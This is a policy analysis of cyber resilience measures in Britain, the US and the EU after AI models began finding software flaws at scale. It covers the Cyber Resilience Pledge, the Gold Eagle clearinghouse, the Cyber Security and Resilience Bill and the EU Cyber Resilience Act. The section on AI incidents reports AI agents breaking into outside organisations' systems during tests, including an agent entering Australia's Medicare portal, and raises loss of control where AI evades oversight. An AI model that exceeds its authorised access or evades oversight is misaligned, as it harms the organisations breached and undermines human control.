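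For small businesses, the main problem is often a lack of money or staff. A fine won't give a ten-person company an employee who understands firewalls. In April, ministers promised £90 million over three years to improve cyber resilience, including among small and medium-sized businesses. In November, they added a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of a first Cyber Essentials certificate for smaller companies, as techUK reported in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI in defence, so the gap between large and small companies may grow. But a lack of resources is mainly a reason to spare small companies from penalties, since a large bank can afford to install its updates.

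Customers and insurers can put pressure on companies without legislation. A manufacturer can refuse to buy from a supplier with poor security, and an insurer can charge that supplier more or decline to cover it. They can also take account of the supplier's circumstances, which is hard to do in a general rule. But this pressure depends on bargaining power. A small business usually can't make its cloud provider change anything, and a company whose customers never ask about security won't feel any pressure from them. The British government is still relying heavily on large customers to apply this pressure.

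### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

The requests in the Cyber Resilience Pledge predate Mythos Preview. Ministers first made them in a letter to company chairs and chief executives on 13 October 2025. In April 2026, Jarvis announced that companies would be able to sign up to them publicly. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses to encourage them to join. She argued that the actions were practical and "proven to work", according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. The government formally launched the Pledge on 7 July, but early take-up was limited.

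The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald has put its signed copy, *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*, on its website. It contains three main commitments.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Deadline after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Make cyber security a board responsibility | Carry out every action in the Cyber Governance Code of Practice | None |
| | Have all board members take the NCSC's governance training | Three months, then every year |
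| Join Early Warning | Register for the NCSC's free alerts | One month |
| Require Cyber Essentials across supply chains | Register for the tool that shows which suppliers hold the certificate | Two months |
| | Audit the whole supply chain and discuss the results at board level | None |
| | Decide, according to risk, which suppliers must have the certificate | None |

The company must also publish its signed declaration within two months and report on its progress every year. If it fails to carry out any of the actions, it promises to tell the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) why.

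The Pledge sets deadlines only for fairly easy steps, such as registering for a free service or taking a course. Auditing a large company's suppliers and persuading them to get certified could take years, and the Pledge has no deadline for either. Signatories don't have to hold Cyber Essentials themselves, although the government encourages them to. They also don't promise to install updates within any particular time, so signing does little directly to shorten a company's own exposure window.

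DSIT has no formal way of checking whether companies keep their promises, though it can see whether they have registered for Early Warning and the supplier tool. A company that fails to complete an action may have to leave the Pledge but faces no fine. A company that never signs loses only the chance to appear on the government's public list of signatories, whom Jarvis presented as "exemplars of good practice".

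The supply-chain commitment could have more effect than any other part of the Pledge. Suppose a construction group signs the Pledge and finds that 300 of its 1,000 suppliers have Cyber Essentials. Its board might then require certificates from every supplier that can connect to its network, while accepting other evidence from suppliers that can't, such as a caterer. To keep their contracts, those that can connect would have to meet all the Cyber Essentials requirements, including prompt patching. The group also promises to encourage its suppliers to adopt the Pledge's measures, so some of them may require certificates from their own suppliers.

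The scheme isn't really voluntary for those suppliers. They never signed anything, but they could lose a customer, which may hurt a small company more than a fine. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that small firms need help more than penalties. The government does offer some help, including a programme that lets large customers buy hours of expert advice for their suppliers.

To support the supply-chain commitment, the government says some organisations have seen "up to an 80% reduction in incidents" after requiring Cyber Essentials from third parties. The 80% figure is the best result, and the government doesn't give a typical one. Those organisations may have improved their security in other ways at the same time.

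Critics object that companies risk nothing by signing a pledge that carries no sanctions. Luta Security, which advises on handling vulnerability reports, argues more generally that voluntary investment is "clearly not sufficient" and that governments should consider making commercial software vendors liable. Supporters can reply that signing is easy but publicly breaking the promise may harm the company. Customers, investors and journalists can compare the annual update with what the company promised, and a director who has taken the training will find it harder to claim ignorance after an attack. Voluntary schemes can also grow without sanctions. Cyber Essentials certifications rose by almost 20% in a year and Early Warning enrolment by 52%, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

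Still, the objection is largely right about the current Pledge. The annual update has no required format or audit, so a company can report "continued progress" without saying how many of its suppliers have certificates. The companies most willing to sign are also likely to be those that already take security seriously. The government could fix the vague reporting at the next yearly revision by asking every signatory for the same few figures, such as the share of its suppliers with a certificate. The first updates are due around July 2027.

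### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The American government's main voluntary scheme deals with a different problem, the large number of flaw reports that AI models produce, many of them duplicates. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and help distribute patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

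Beyond the clearinghouse, Trump's order directs CISA to issue binding directives for federal civilian agencies and to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. It also asks officials to design a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. The administration has been less hands-off in practice. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June it forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline over security worries, then relented weeks later.

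The Treasury houses Gold Eagle and runs it with CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). SC Media noted in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) that, at the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would manage it from day to day. Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a website built by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute also runs the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established group that helps software makers and people who find flaws in their products deal with vulnerabilities.

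Suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in an open-source library. Ideally, the bank has already told Gold Eagle what it planned to scan, so that other participants could work on something else. The bank then fills in the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* with the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need and, if it has one, a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw works). The person reporting can use a pseudonym. CISA planned to move all its reports to a newer version of the reporting site, VINCE-NT, by 17 November.

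Gold Eagle's software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it, since several companies may run similar models over the same library and find the same mistake. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, the software opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The government has said little about how the software makes these decisions.

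Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes, while coordinators bring in the library's maintainers. Gold Eagle can also pass validated information to companies that run affected systems. VINCE eventually publishes the flaw with suggested remedies, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Some companies will hear about relevant flaws through their industry bodies. WaterISAC promised in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* to pass on what it learns to water utilities. Gold Eagle can't order the maintainers to write a patch or the bank to install it.

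Several experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the scheme could handle much of the problem. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a single database of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who would otherwise have to steal the same information from many companies. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. Chainguard has its own coordination project, Athena. The Linux Foundation also has one, and IBM and Red Hat have one jointly.

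Lorenc and Moussouris both saw some value in Gold Eagle. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about flaws and what they can do about them. This seems right, because the government may know which industries a hostile state is targeting, and that would help a water company choose among 50 patches. Validating reported flaws may be less useful than it sounded in June, since companies have become better at using the models to tell real flaws from false alarms.

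Some supporters of voluntary action think that even a voluntary clearinghouse gives the government too much influence. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that such schemes invite regulatory capture and give the state a view into companies' private algorithms. It argues instead for decentralised disclosure under widely accepted norms, with Anthropic's Project Glasswing as its example. But under Glasswing a private company chooses which defenders get early access, and a small utility may have no more say in that choice than in a government scheme.

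### The legal risks of sharing

A company that wants to join Gold Eagle has to consider what might happen to the information it shares. The 2015 Act limits companies' liability for sharing information, exempts that information from freedom of information requests, and protects companies from some antitrust claims and some action by regulators. Sharing a document also doesn't automatically waive its legal privilege (the right to keep lawyers' advice confidential), as Inside Privacy explains in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

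The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Wiley Rein, a law firm, advises companies to check whether these protections cover everything they do through Gold Eagle, and to seek contractual protection where they don't. A bank might also have promised a software supplier to keep any flaws confidential, so sharing them could break the contract. Paul Hastings, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, adds that companies should ask whether they could meet faster patching timelines. This matters because a company that fails to act on a warning may look worse in court than one that never knew of the flaw.

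The protections may not last long either. They lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in 2025, and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a provision in the annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, as Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Voluntary sharing in the United States therefore depends on legislation and faces the same delays its supporters complain about.

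### The National Cyber Action Plan

The British government describes the Cyber Resilience Pledge as a central pillar of its National Cyber Action Plan, but it had not published the plan by 3 December 2026. It first intended to release a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025, then renamed it an action plan. The plan was close to publication in July when Keir Starmer's resignation as prime minister delayed it, and officials missed another date in mid-November. Martin, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were now aiming for 9 December. On 3 December the Cabinet Office said that Jarvis would launch the plan the following week.

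This plan was about a year late, even though a government doesn't need Parliament's approval to publish one. Political trouble can evidently delay voluntary measures as well as laws, although a single piece of guidance can come out in days.

The plan will combine advice with legal requirements. The Cabinet Office has announced that it will ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransoms. Medium and large private companies will still be able to pay but will have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and disclose any payment, according to Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen verboten werden* (2026). These measures require legislation, and ministers intend to include them in a National Security Bill, which they expect to introduce in 2027.

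## The case for binding duties on companies

People who want binding duties argue that a company pays for only part of the damage from a cyberattack, so it spends too little on security. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the company and its partners up to £1.9 billion, according to ITPro's *Businesses need to boost cyber resilience, here's how*. JLR's suppliers had no say in how it protected its network. A parliamentary committee warned that attacks like those in 2025 could devastate "not just targeted companies, but consumers and wider supply chains", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting Cyber-Threats Prompt Calls For Economic Security Bill*.

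### Why companies may spend too little

Suppose a company could spend £1 million on security to remove a 10% chance of an attack that does £20 million of damage. On average the spending would prevent £2 million of damage, so it would be worthwhile for the country as a whole. But if only £6 million of the damage would fall on the company, it would save £600,000 on average, and a board that answers to shareholders would probably refuse. Economists call the other £14 million an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A legal duty would make the company spend the money anyway.

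AI models that find software flaws make attacks more likely, which gives companies their own reason to spend more on security. If the chance of the attack doubles to 20%, removing the risk saves the company £1.2 million on average, and it no longer needs a law to persuade it. But the company's interests can still differ from the country's. If removing the risk cost £3 million instead, the spending would now benefit the country by preventing £4 million of damage, while the company would still lose money.

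According to government figures cited in ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, a cyber attack on the electricity networks of London and the South East could cost the economy up to £442 billion over five years. That estimate is for a very bad case, but no network company could pay more than a fraction of it. The threat of lawsuits or fines after an attack can't make a company take full account of a loss many times larger than it could pay, which is a reason to set rules beforehand.

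The argument is much weaker for a company whose breach would hurt few outsiders. A design studio that loses its own files suffers most of the harm itself. The economic case therefore supports duties that grow with the damage a company's breach would do to others, rather than one rule for every business.

A company's size is a poor guide to that damage, because attackers can reach a careful company through a careless supplier. Many businesses pay a managed service provider to run their IT. The provider has administrator logins to all its clients' networks, so if it is slow to patch one system, it may expose every client at once. Clients can't easily see how quickly the provider installs updates. A legal minimum standard would protect all of them without each having to negotiate one.

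Supporters of compulsion also think that the companies most in need of a warning are the least likely to act on it, because a company without its own security team may never hear of the NCSC guidance that better-staffed companies read. In August it emerged that hackers linked to Iran had knocked a small British power plant offline for four days by attacking industrial controllers exposed to the internet, ITPro reported. Government guidance tells companies to take such equipment off the internet where they can. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that 30% of manufacturers told the trade body Make UK that an incident had hit them or their supply chain in the past year, and only half of those had a plan for responding to one. These cases show that weaknesses persist despite the advice, though a law would help only if companies followed it more closely than they follow the advice.

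### What the Lords committee wants

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee called for wider regulation in *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience*, published on 16 November 2026. The committee's main concern was that one emergency can set off another. It said existing government plans were largely out of date and dealt with power cuts, water shortages and cyber attacks separately (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). Its chair, Baroness Coussins, gave the example of a cyber attack that causes a power cut, which stops transport and then empties the shops (LBC, *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats*).

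Food shows why the committee looked beyond power stations and water companies. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets, so an attack on one of them could affect millions of customers. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* describes how hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at European supermarket chains and spoiled their food. A supermarket has a strong interest in keeping its own fridges running, but less reason to pay for the spare capacity the country would need if a competitor failed.

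The committee said the government's new cyber law would set "useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). It urged ministers to regulate more of the economy and to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser who gave evidence to the committee, said the government's plans were inadequate given the severity of the threat.

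The committee also proposed legally requiring public and private organisations in sectors including food, energy, water and pharmaceuticals to carry out routine stress tests. In a stress test, an organisation rehearses a severe failure to see whether it can keep its essential services going. Kendall and Jarvis had asked companies to do something similar voluntarily. Like the NCSC's advice on containment, a compulsory test would help even against zero-days.

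### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires

The committee found the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill too narrow. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they didn't design it around AI. The bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which already cover some essential services and digital companies. *A New Cyber Order* (Arzuaga, 2026) sets out who is covered now, and Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* gives the thresholds for the groups the bill adds.

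| Organisations | Which ones | Position under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, transport, drinking water, health care and parts of the internet's infrastructure | Those that meet tests of size and importance | Already covered |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services | Those that meet similar tests | Already covered |
| Managed service providers | Some medium and large ones | Newly covered |
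| Data centres | Capacity of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner | Newly covered |
| Large load controllers, which adjust customers' appliances remotely | Control of 300 megawatts or more | Newly covered |
| Critical suppliers | Those that a regulator designates | Newly covered |

The last group, critical suppliers, could matter most for attacks through suppliers. A regulator can designate a company as critical if an attack on it would disrupt what it supplies and so seriously harm the economy or daily life. For instance, a laboratory that tests blood for several hospitals might qualify. Later regulations will set out exactly what critical suppliers have to do.

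Organisations under the 2018 rules must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to manage risks to their networks, as Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains. The Bill keeps this flexible approach and doesn't prescribe specific measures such as the 14-day patching limit in Cyber Essentials. Its effect on a company's exposure window will depend largely on how regulators interpret the duty, and they could use the NCSC's guidance as a benchmark. A water company that took three months to patch a public website might struggle to defend the delay when the NCSC had suggested five days.

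The Bill's reporting rules are more precise. An organisation must notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The current rules require only one report, within 72 hours, and cover only incidents that have done harm. The Bill also covers incidents that are capable of doing harm, such as when an intruder has got into a hospital's network but hasn't yet disrupted anything.

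Suppose a managed service provider discovers at 9am on Monday that someone has stolen an administrator's login. By 9am on Tuesday it must give both its regulator (the Information Commissioner) and the NCSC basic details of the incident and the affected service. By 9am on Thursday it must report what it knows about the cause and consequences. It must then identify and tell the customers the incident has probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres and digital services have the same duty to customers.

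That order is slow when an attacker can act within hours. By the time the law requires the provider to warn its customers, the intruder could have been using the stolen login on the customers' networks for three days. The provider can warn them sooner, and a good one would. The NCSC might also use the first notification to alert others. But if speed is the reason for regulating, Parliament could reasonably have required the provider to warn customers first.

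The bill would let regulators impose higher fines than they can now and link them to a company's turnover, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). A fixed maximum that would ruin a small provider might be a minor expense for a large cloud company.

The Bill also lets ministers order regulated organisations to take specific steps when a cyber threat endangers national security. Hunton's examples are closer monitoring and dividing up high-risk networks, both of which the NCSC already recommends. In an emergency, ministers could turn the agency's advice into an order for those organisations within days, without going back to Parliament. This partly answers the objection that law is too slow for AI. In August the government proposed a further power to stop essential services buying from suppliers that threaten national security.

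None of this is binding until the Bill becomes law. In October, the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was still working and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat. When the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, MPs rejected one of them, Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

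After both Houses agree, ministers will still need to consult on and pass the detailed regulations before enforcement begins, probably in 2028. That will be a decade after the regulations the Bill updates, as Martin notes, and about two years after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Reporting AI incidents and near misses

In October 2026 the government said it would explore changes to the Bill and the rules around it to deal with AI. This followed a series of cases in which AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Ministers wanted to find out how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They were also concerned about loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight.

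A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't. If an AI agent reached a hospital's login system before staff stopped it, other hospitals could learn from a report of it without anyone having been harmed. The Bill's wider definition of an incident may already cover some near misses at regulated organisations. It doesn't clearly cover the developer of an agent that escaped, who may know much more about why it happened.

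Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She pointed out that the reporting duty might apply only to victims. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment partly answers her criticism, but ministers still have to consult industry and write the regulations.

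Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks raised a practical problem with reporting duties in Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. The Bill's 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so a company that notices nothing for months hasn't missed it. Baker wants reporting rules to come with proper monitoring of what agents do while they run. Her company sells security products, but the point is sound, because a reporting duty on its own could reward companies for not looking for incidents.

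### Between advice and law

Some official advice already has legal force behind it. A financial supervisor can write to the banks it oversees about what it expects, without making a new rule. The letter may read like the NCSC's guidance, but the supervisor can inspect the banks and penalise them for poor risk management. If a bank ignores the letter and attackers then use a flaw it was slow to patch, the supervisor can use the letter as evidence that the bank knew what it should have done.

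New York's financial regulator gave its advice on patching timelines in a supervisory letter, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has the powers to do the same. A supervisor can send a letter as quickly as the NCSC can publish a blog post, and banks have much more reason to act on the letter. But companies may not know which parts they can safely decline to follow, legislators don't debate the contents, and companies without a supervisor never receive one.

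Company reporting rules apply to a different group. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the boards of large listed companies make a declaration about their controls. In October the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, clarified what this means for cyber security, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Before signing, boards have to consider whether their controls work, but they don't have to guarantee that the company is secure or reveal commercially sensitive technical details.

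An article in PoliticsHome argues that the Code is too weak because boards need only "have regard" to cyber threats. It calls for minimum standards of preparedness that take account of a company's size and importance to the economy, starting with a duty to assess and report on digital resilience. That duty would cover Marks & Spencer (M&S), the retailer that lost more than £100 million to an attack in 2025, but not JLR, which belongs to India's Tata group and isn't listed in London. A rule based on how much a company's failure would harm others would cover both.

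### The EU's wider law

The European Union replaced its original network security directive with a broader one, NIS2, in January 2023. NIS2 covers more sectors than the British Bill and requires specific security measures, as Natalie Donovan of Slaughter and May explained in ITPro's *Cyber resilience in the UK*. Companies under NIS2 therefore know more clearly what they must do, while British regulators can more easily change their expectations as attackers get faster.

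A directive has little effect on companies until each member state writes it into national law. Member states had to do this for NIS2 by 17 October 2024. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, by July 2026 the European Commission had referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to show that they had done so, and had asked the court to impose financial penalties. The Commission had also proposed amendments in January to simplify compliance. The EU adopted its law years before Britain, but companies in some of its largest economies were still waiting for the national rules when Mythos Preview appeared.

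### Enforcement, cost and reach

Businesses could respond to a legal duty by producing documents instead of improving their security. A company can write a patching policy, have the board approve it and still leave an old server unpatched. NCC Group, a security company, supports the Bill but has questioned whether its requirements will "translate into measurable improvements". Experience with the 2018 regulations gives some reason for doubt. Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, told regulators during the Commons committee stage that some in industry were concerned about low levels of reporting and enforcement (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*).

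Practical tests would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper. The cyber security consultant Jen Ellis expects regulators to ask organisations for more proof that they can withstand an attack, and the Lords committee's stress tests would provide some of that proof. But someone has to set these tests and check the results. In a Commons debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 10*, one MP warned that regulators short of skilled staff would enforce the law slowly and inconsistently. He wanted ministers to report within a year on whether regulators and the companies they oversee had enough resources.

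The companies may be short of people too. In 2024 a parliamentary committee reported that 42% of operators of essential services said they lacked the skills and capacity to meet their existing NIS duties, according to Computer Weekly's *Government not facing up to CNI cyber risks, committee warns*. Those operators run power, water and transport, so the shortage isn't confined to small businesses. If they can't hire the staff to meet their current duties, heavier fines won't help much unless the government also does something about training.

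Cost is a more serious problem for smaller companies. AGCC's *Businesses face tougher reporting regime under cyber security proposals* reported that MPs asked how managed service providers and suppliers new to regulation would cope with the expense. The Bill spares the smallest managed service providers, but a regulator might still designate a small company as a critical supplier because an essential service depends on it. In that case there is a strong economic argument for a duty that the company would struggle to afford. The regulator could allow more time, or the government could help with the cost, as it already does for Cyber Essentials. Palo Alto Networks warned more broadly against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", though it favours practical security rules.

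Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, proposed replacing the current system of multiple regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which would also recommend new sectors for regulation as threats change. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, he considers the Bill too narrow because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors. The government has rejected a single regulator, as its predecessor did in 2024. A single office could share scarce specialists across sectors, but it would know less than the energy regulator about how a power station works and which updates could safely wait.

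The Bill's exclusions are its hardest part to defend on economic grounds. Attacks on JLR and M&S helped make the case for new law, but both companies fall outside the Bill, as an MP pointed out in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting)*. Most of the public sector and nearly all of Britain's millions of businesses also fall outside it. ISC2, an association of cyber security professionals, told MPs that the government could improve security in the excluded sectors through non-legislative measures, including the National Cyber Action Plan.

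The law will still affect some of these businesses indirectly. Customers that have to comply will probably ask more of their suppliers, and insurers may raise their requirements, according to Mondaq's overview of the Bill. The Cyber Resilience Pledge also relies on customers to put pressure on suppliers through contracts. But a regulator can ask a hospital or water company covered by the Bill what it did about its suppliers, and fine it if the answer isn't good enough.

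## The case for putting the burden on software makers and AI developers

Britain directs its advice and its planned legal duties mainly at companies that use software. Critics say this burdens the wrong party, because those companies didn't write the flawed code or build the AI models that search it. A hospital with a faulty file server, for example, can't install a fix until the maker writes one.

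One maker's work can also protect millions of users at once. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found by Anthropic's previous model, according to a security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*. Few companies that use Firefox could have done this themselves. A failure at one supplier can spread just as widely. In *Minister Lloyd speech on software security and cyber resilience*, Lloyd (2026) described a ransomware attack on a software supplier that delayed flights across Europe, although nobody had attacked an airport directly.

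### Why makers build up technical debt

Much of the support for this view comes from the NCSC, even though it mostly advises users. Whitehouse blames the coming patch wave on technical debt rather than ignorance. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as writing in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak.

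A buyer choosing between two payroll programs can compare their prices and features, but usually can't tell which has fewer flaws. The government acknowledged this "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers" in its impact assessment for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A maker that spends an extra year removing flaws and charges more may therefore lose customers to its competitor. Standard software licences also limit what a maker owes its customers after a breach, so the maker bears little of the cost.

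Software makers could put off dealing with old flaws while they were expensive to find. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD found several dozen for under $20,000, and attackers may soon be able to search other products as cheaply. The result would be the "forced correction" that Whitehouse expects, in which makers have to fix years of accumulated flaws in a short time. The makers write the fixes, but their customers have to test and install them and put up with the interruptions. If 10,000 companies each spend £200 of staff time on an urgent update, the total is £2 million. Preventing the flaw might have cost the maker £300,000, but the maker would have saved none of that £2 million by doing so.

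Customers share some of the responsibility. Many keep old systems running for years after the maker stops supporting them. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC wants customers to replace any systems they can't bring back into support. In November, the NCSC criticised buyers as well as makers when it complained about "tech on the cheap".

### What secure design can prevent

The NCSC has asked makers to adopt memory safety and containment technologies. Both deal mainly with memory errors, in which a program reads or changes memory it shouldn't. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that such errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it gave CVE numbers to each year.

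A memory-safe language such as Rust or Java checks for these errors automatically. If the programmers of FreeBSD's file-sharing server had used one, the server would not have copied the attacker's excess data. It might have stopped working, but the attacker couldn't have taken over the machine that way. The check doesn't correct mistakes in the programmer's reasoning, so FFmpeg's decoder could still confuse a real video slice's number with the one that means "no owner", but it couldn't write outside its memory as a result.

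Rewriting an operating system in a new language would take years and introduce new mistakes, so makers tend to use memory-safe languages for new code. Hardware containment can protect more of the old code. The best-known design is CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. CHERI attaches limits to each pointer, a value that records where in memory something is, and the processor blocks any attempt to use the pointer outside those limits. Programmers can often adapt existing code with fairly small changes, but customers need new chips to benefit.

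CHERI also lets programmers divide a program into compartments. An attacker who takes over the part of a browser that decodes images would then have to find another flaw to reach saved passwords. This is the same idea as dividing up a company's network, but the software maker does it once for all its customers.

| Type of flaw | Example | Memory-safe language | Hardware containment |
|---|---|---|---|
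| Writing outside the memory set aside | The FreeBSD file-sharing flaw | Prevents it, except in code that switches the checks off | Blocks it, though the program may crash |
| Using memory after giving it up | A browser that keeps using a page element it has deleted | Prevents it, with the same exception | Blocks it with extra software support |
| Running a stranger's text as a command | The GitHub comment flaw that British officials found | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it, but compartments may limit the damage |
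| Missing or mistaken permission check | A login page that admits the wrong person | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |

Attackers would probably turn to the last two types as memory errors became rarer. Anthropic's experiment with logic bugs suggests that AI models are getting better at finding those too. Software makers would still need to review their designs, test their products and ship them with safe settings.

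### From voluntary pledges to the Cyber Resilience Act

The US government first tried to persuade software makers to improve security voluntarily. In May 2024 CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies, which promised to work towards seven goals within a year. The goals included using fewer default passwords, reducing entire classes of flaws, such as memory errors, and getting more customers to install patches. More than 250 companies eventually signed, but CISA couldn't penalise any that made no progress. Two senior advisers who had led the work left the agency in April 2025. Martin says the Trump administration has also rolled back several of its predecessor's security requirements for companies that sell software to the federal government. Those requirements had more force than the pledge, because a supplier could lose government business by ignoring them.

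Britain also relied mostly on persuasion. The main exception is a law that has set basic security requirements for makers of consumer smart devices since 2024. For software, Britain has a voluntary code of practice, and in January 2026 Lloyd launched a scheme in which companies act as "ambassadors" for software security.

The European Union imposes legal duties on makers through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, when the first duties took effect, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure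 is available. They must also report severe security incidents, with the same first two deadlines and about a month for the final report.

Most of the Act's other requirements, including its fines, don't apply until December 2027, as the legal text on EUR-Lex shows.

| Issue | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Makers report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Organisations that support open-source projects take on limited reporting duties |
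| Fixing flaws | The Act doesn't require a fix | Makers must provide security updates throughout the support period, usually at least five years |
| New products | No new design requirements | Makers can't sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must choose secure default settings |
| Older products | The reporting duty applies | The design and update duties apply only if the maker substantially modifies the product |
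| Fines | The article on fines doesn't yet apply | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Reports go through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, to a national incident response team, which passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. Makers must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves. *Get Ready*, a law firm's briefing for its clients (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), explains that the response team can warn users itself if a maker is slow to do so. A company that would otherwise hear nothing until the patch came out could then turn off the affected feature, for instance, or block outside connections to it.

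The reporting duty covers few of the flaws that AI models find. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a maker has to report a serious flaw only if it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw maliciously. Most of the flaws that Project Glasswing's participants have found would therefore fall outside the duty. This limit is reasonable because a central list of thousands of unpatched flaws would be valuable to attackers. But it means the duty can speed up the response to attacks without doing much to clear the backlog of unpatched flaws before attackers exploit them.

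The Act will be slow to reduce technical debt in older products, because makers do not have to redesign anything sold before December 2027 unless they substantially modify it. A factory controller bought in 2025 might still be running in 2040. Software that people use only through a browser falls outside the Act, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, although other EU rules cover some online services.

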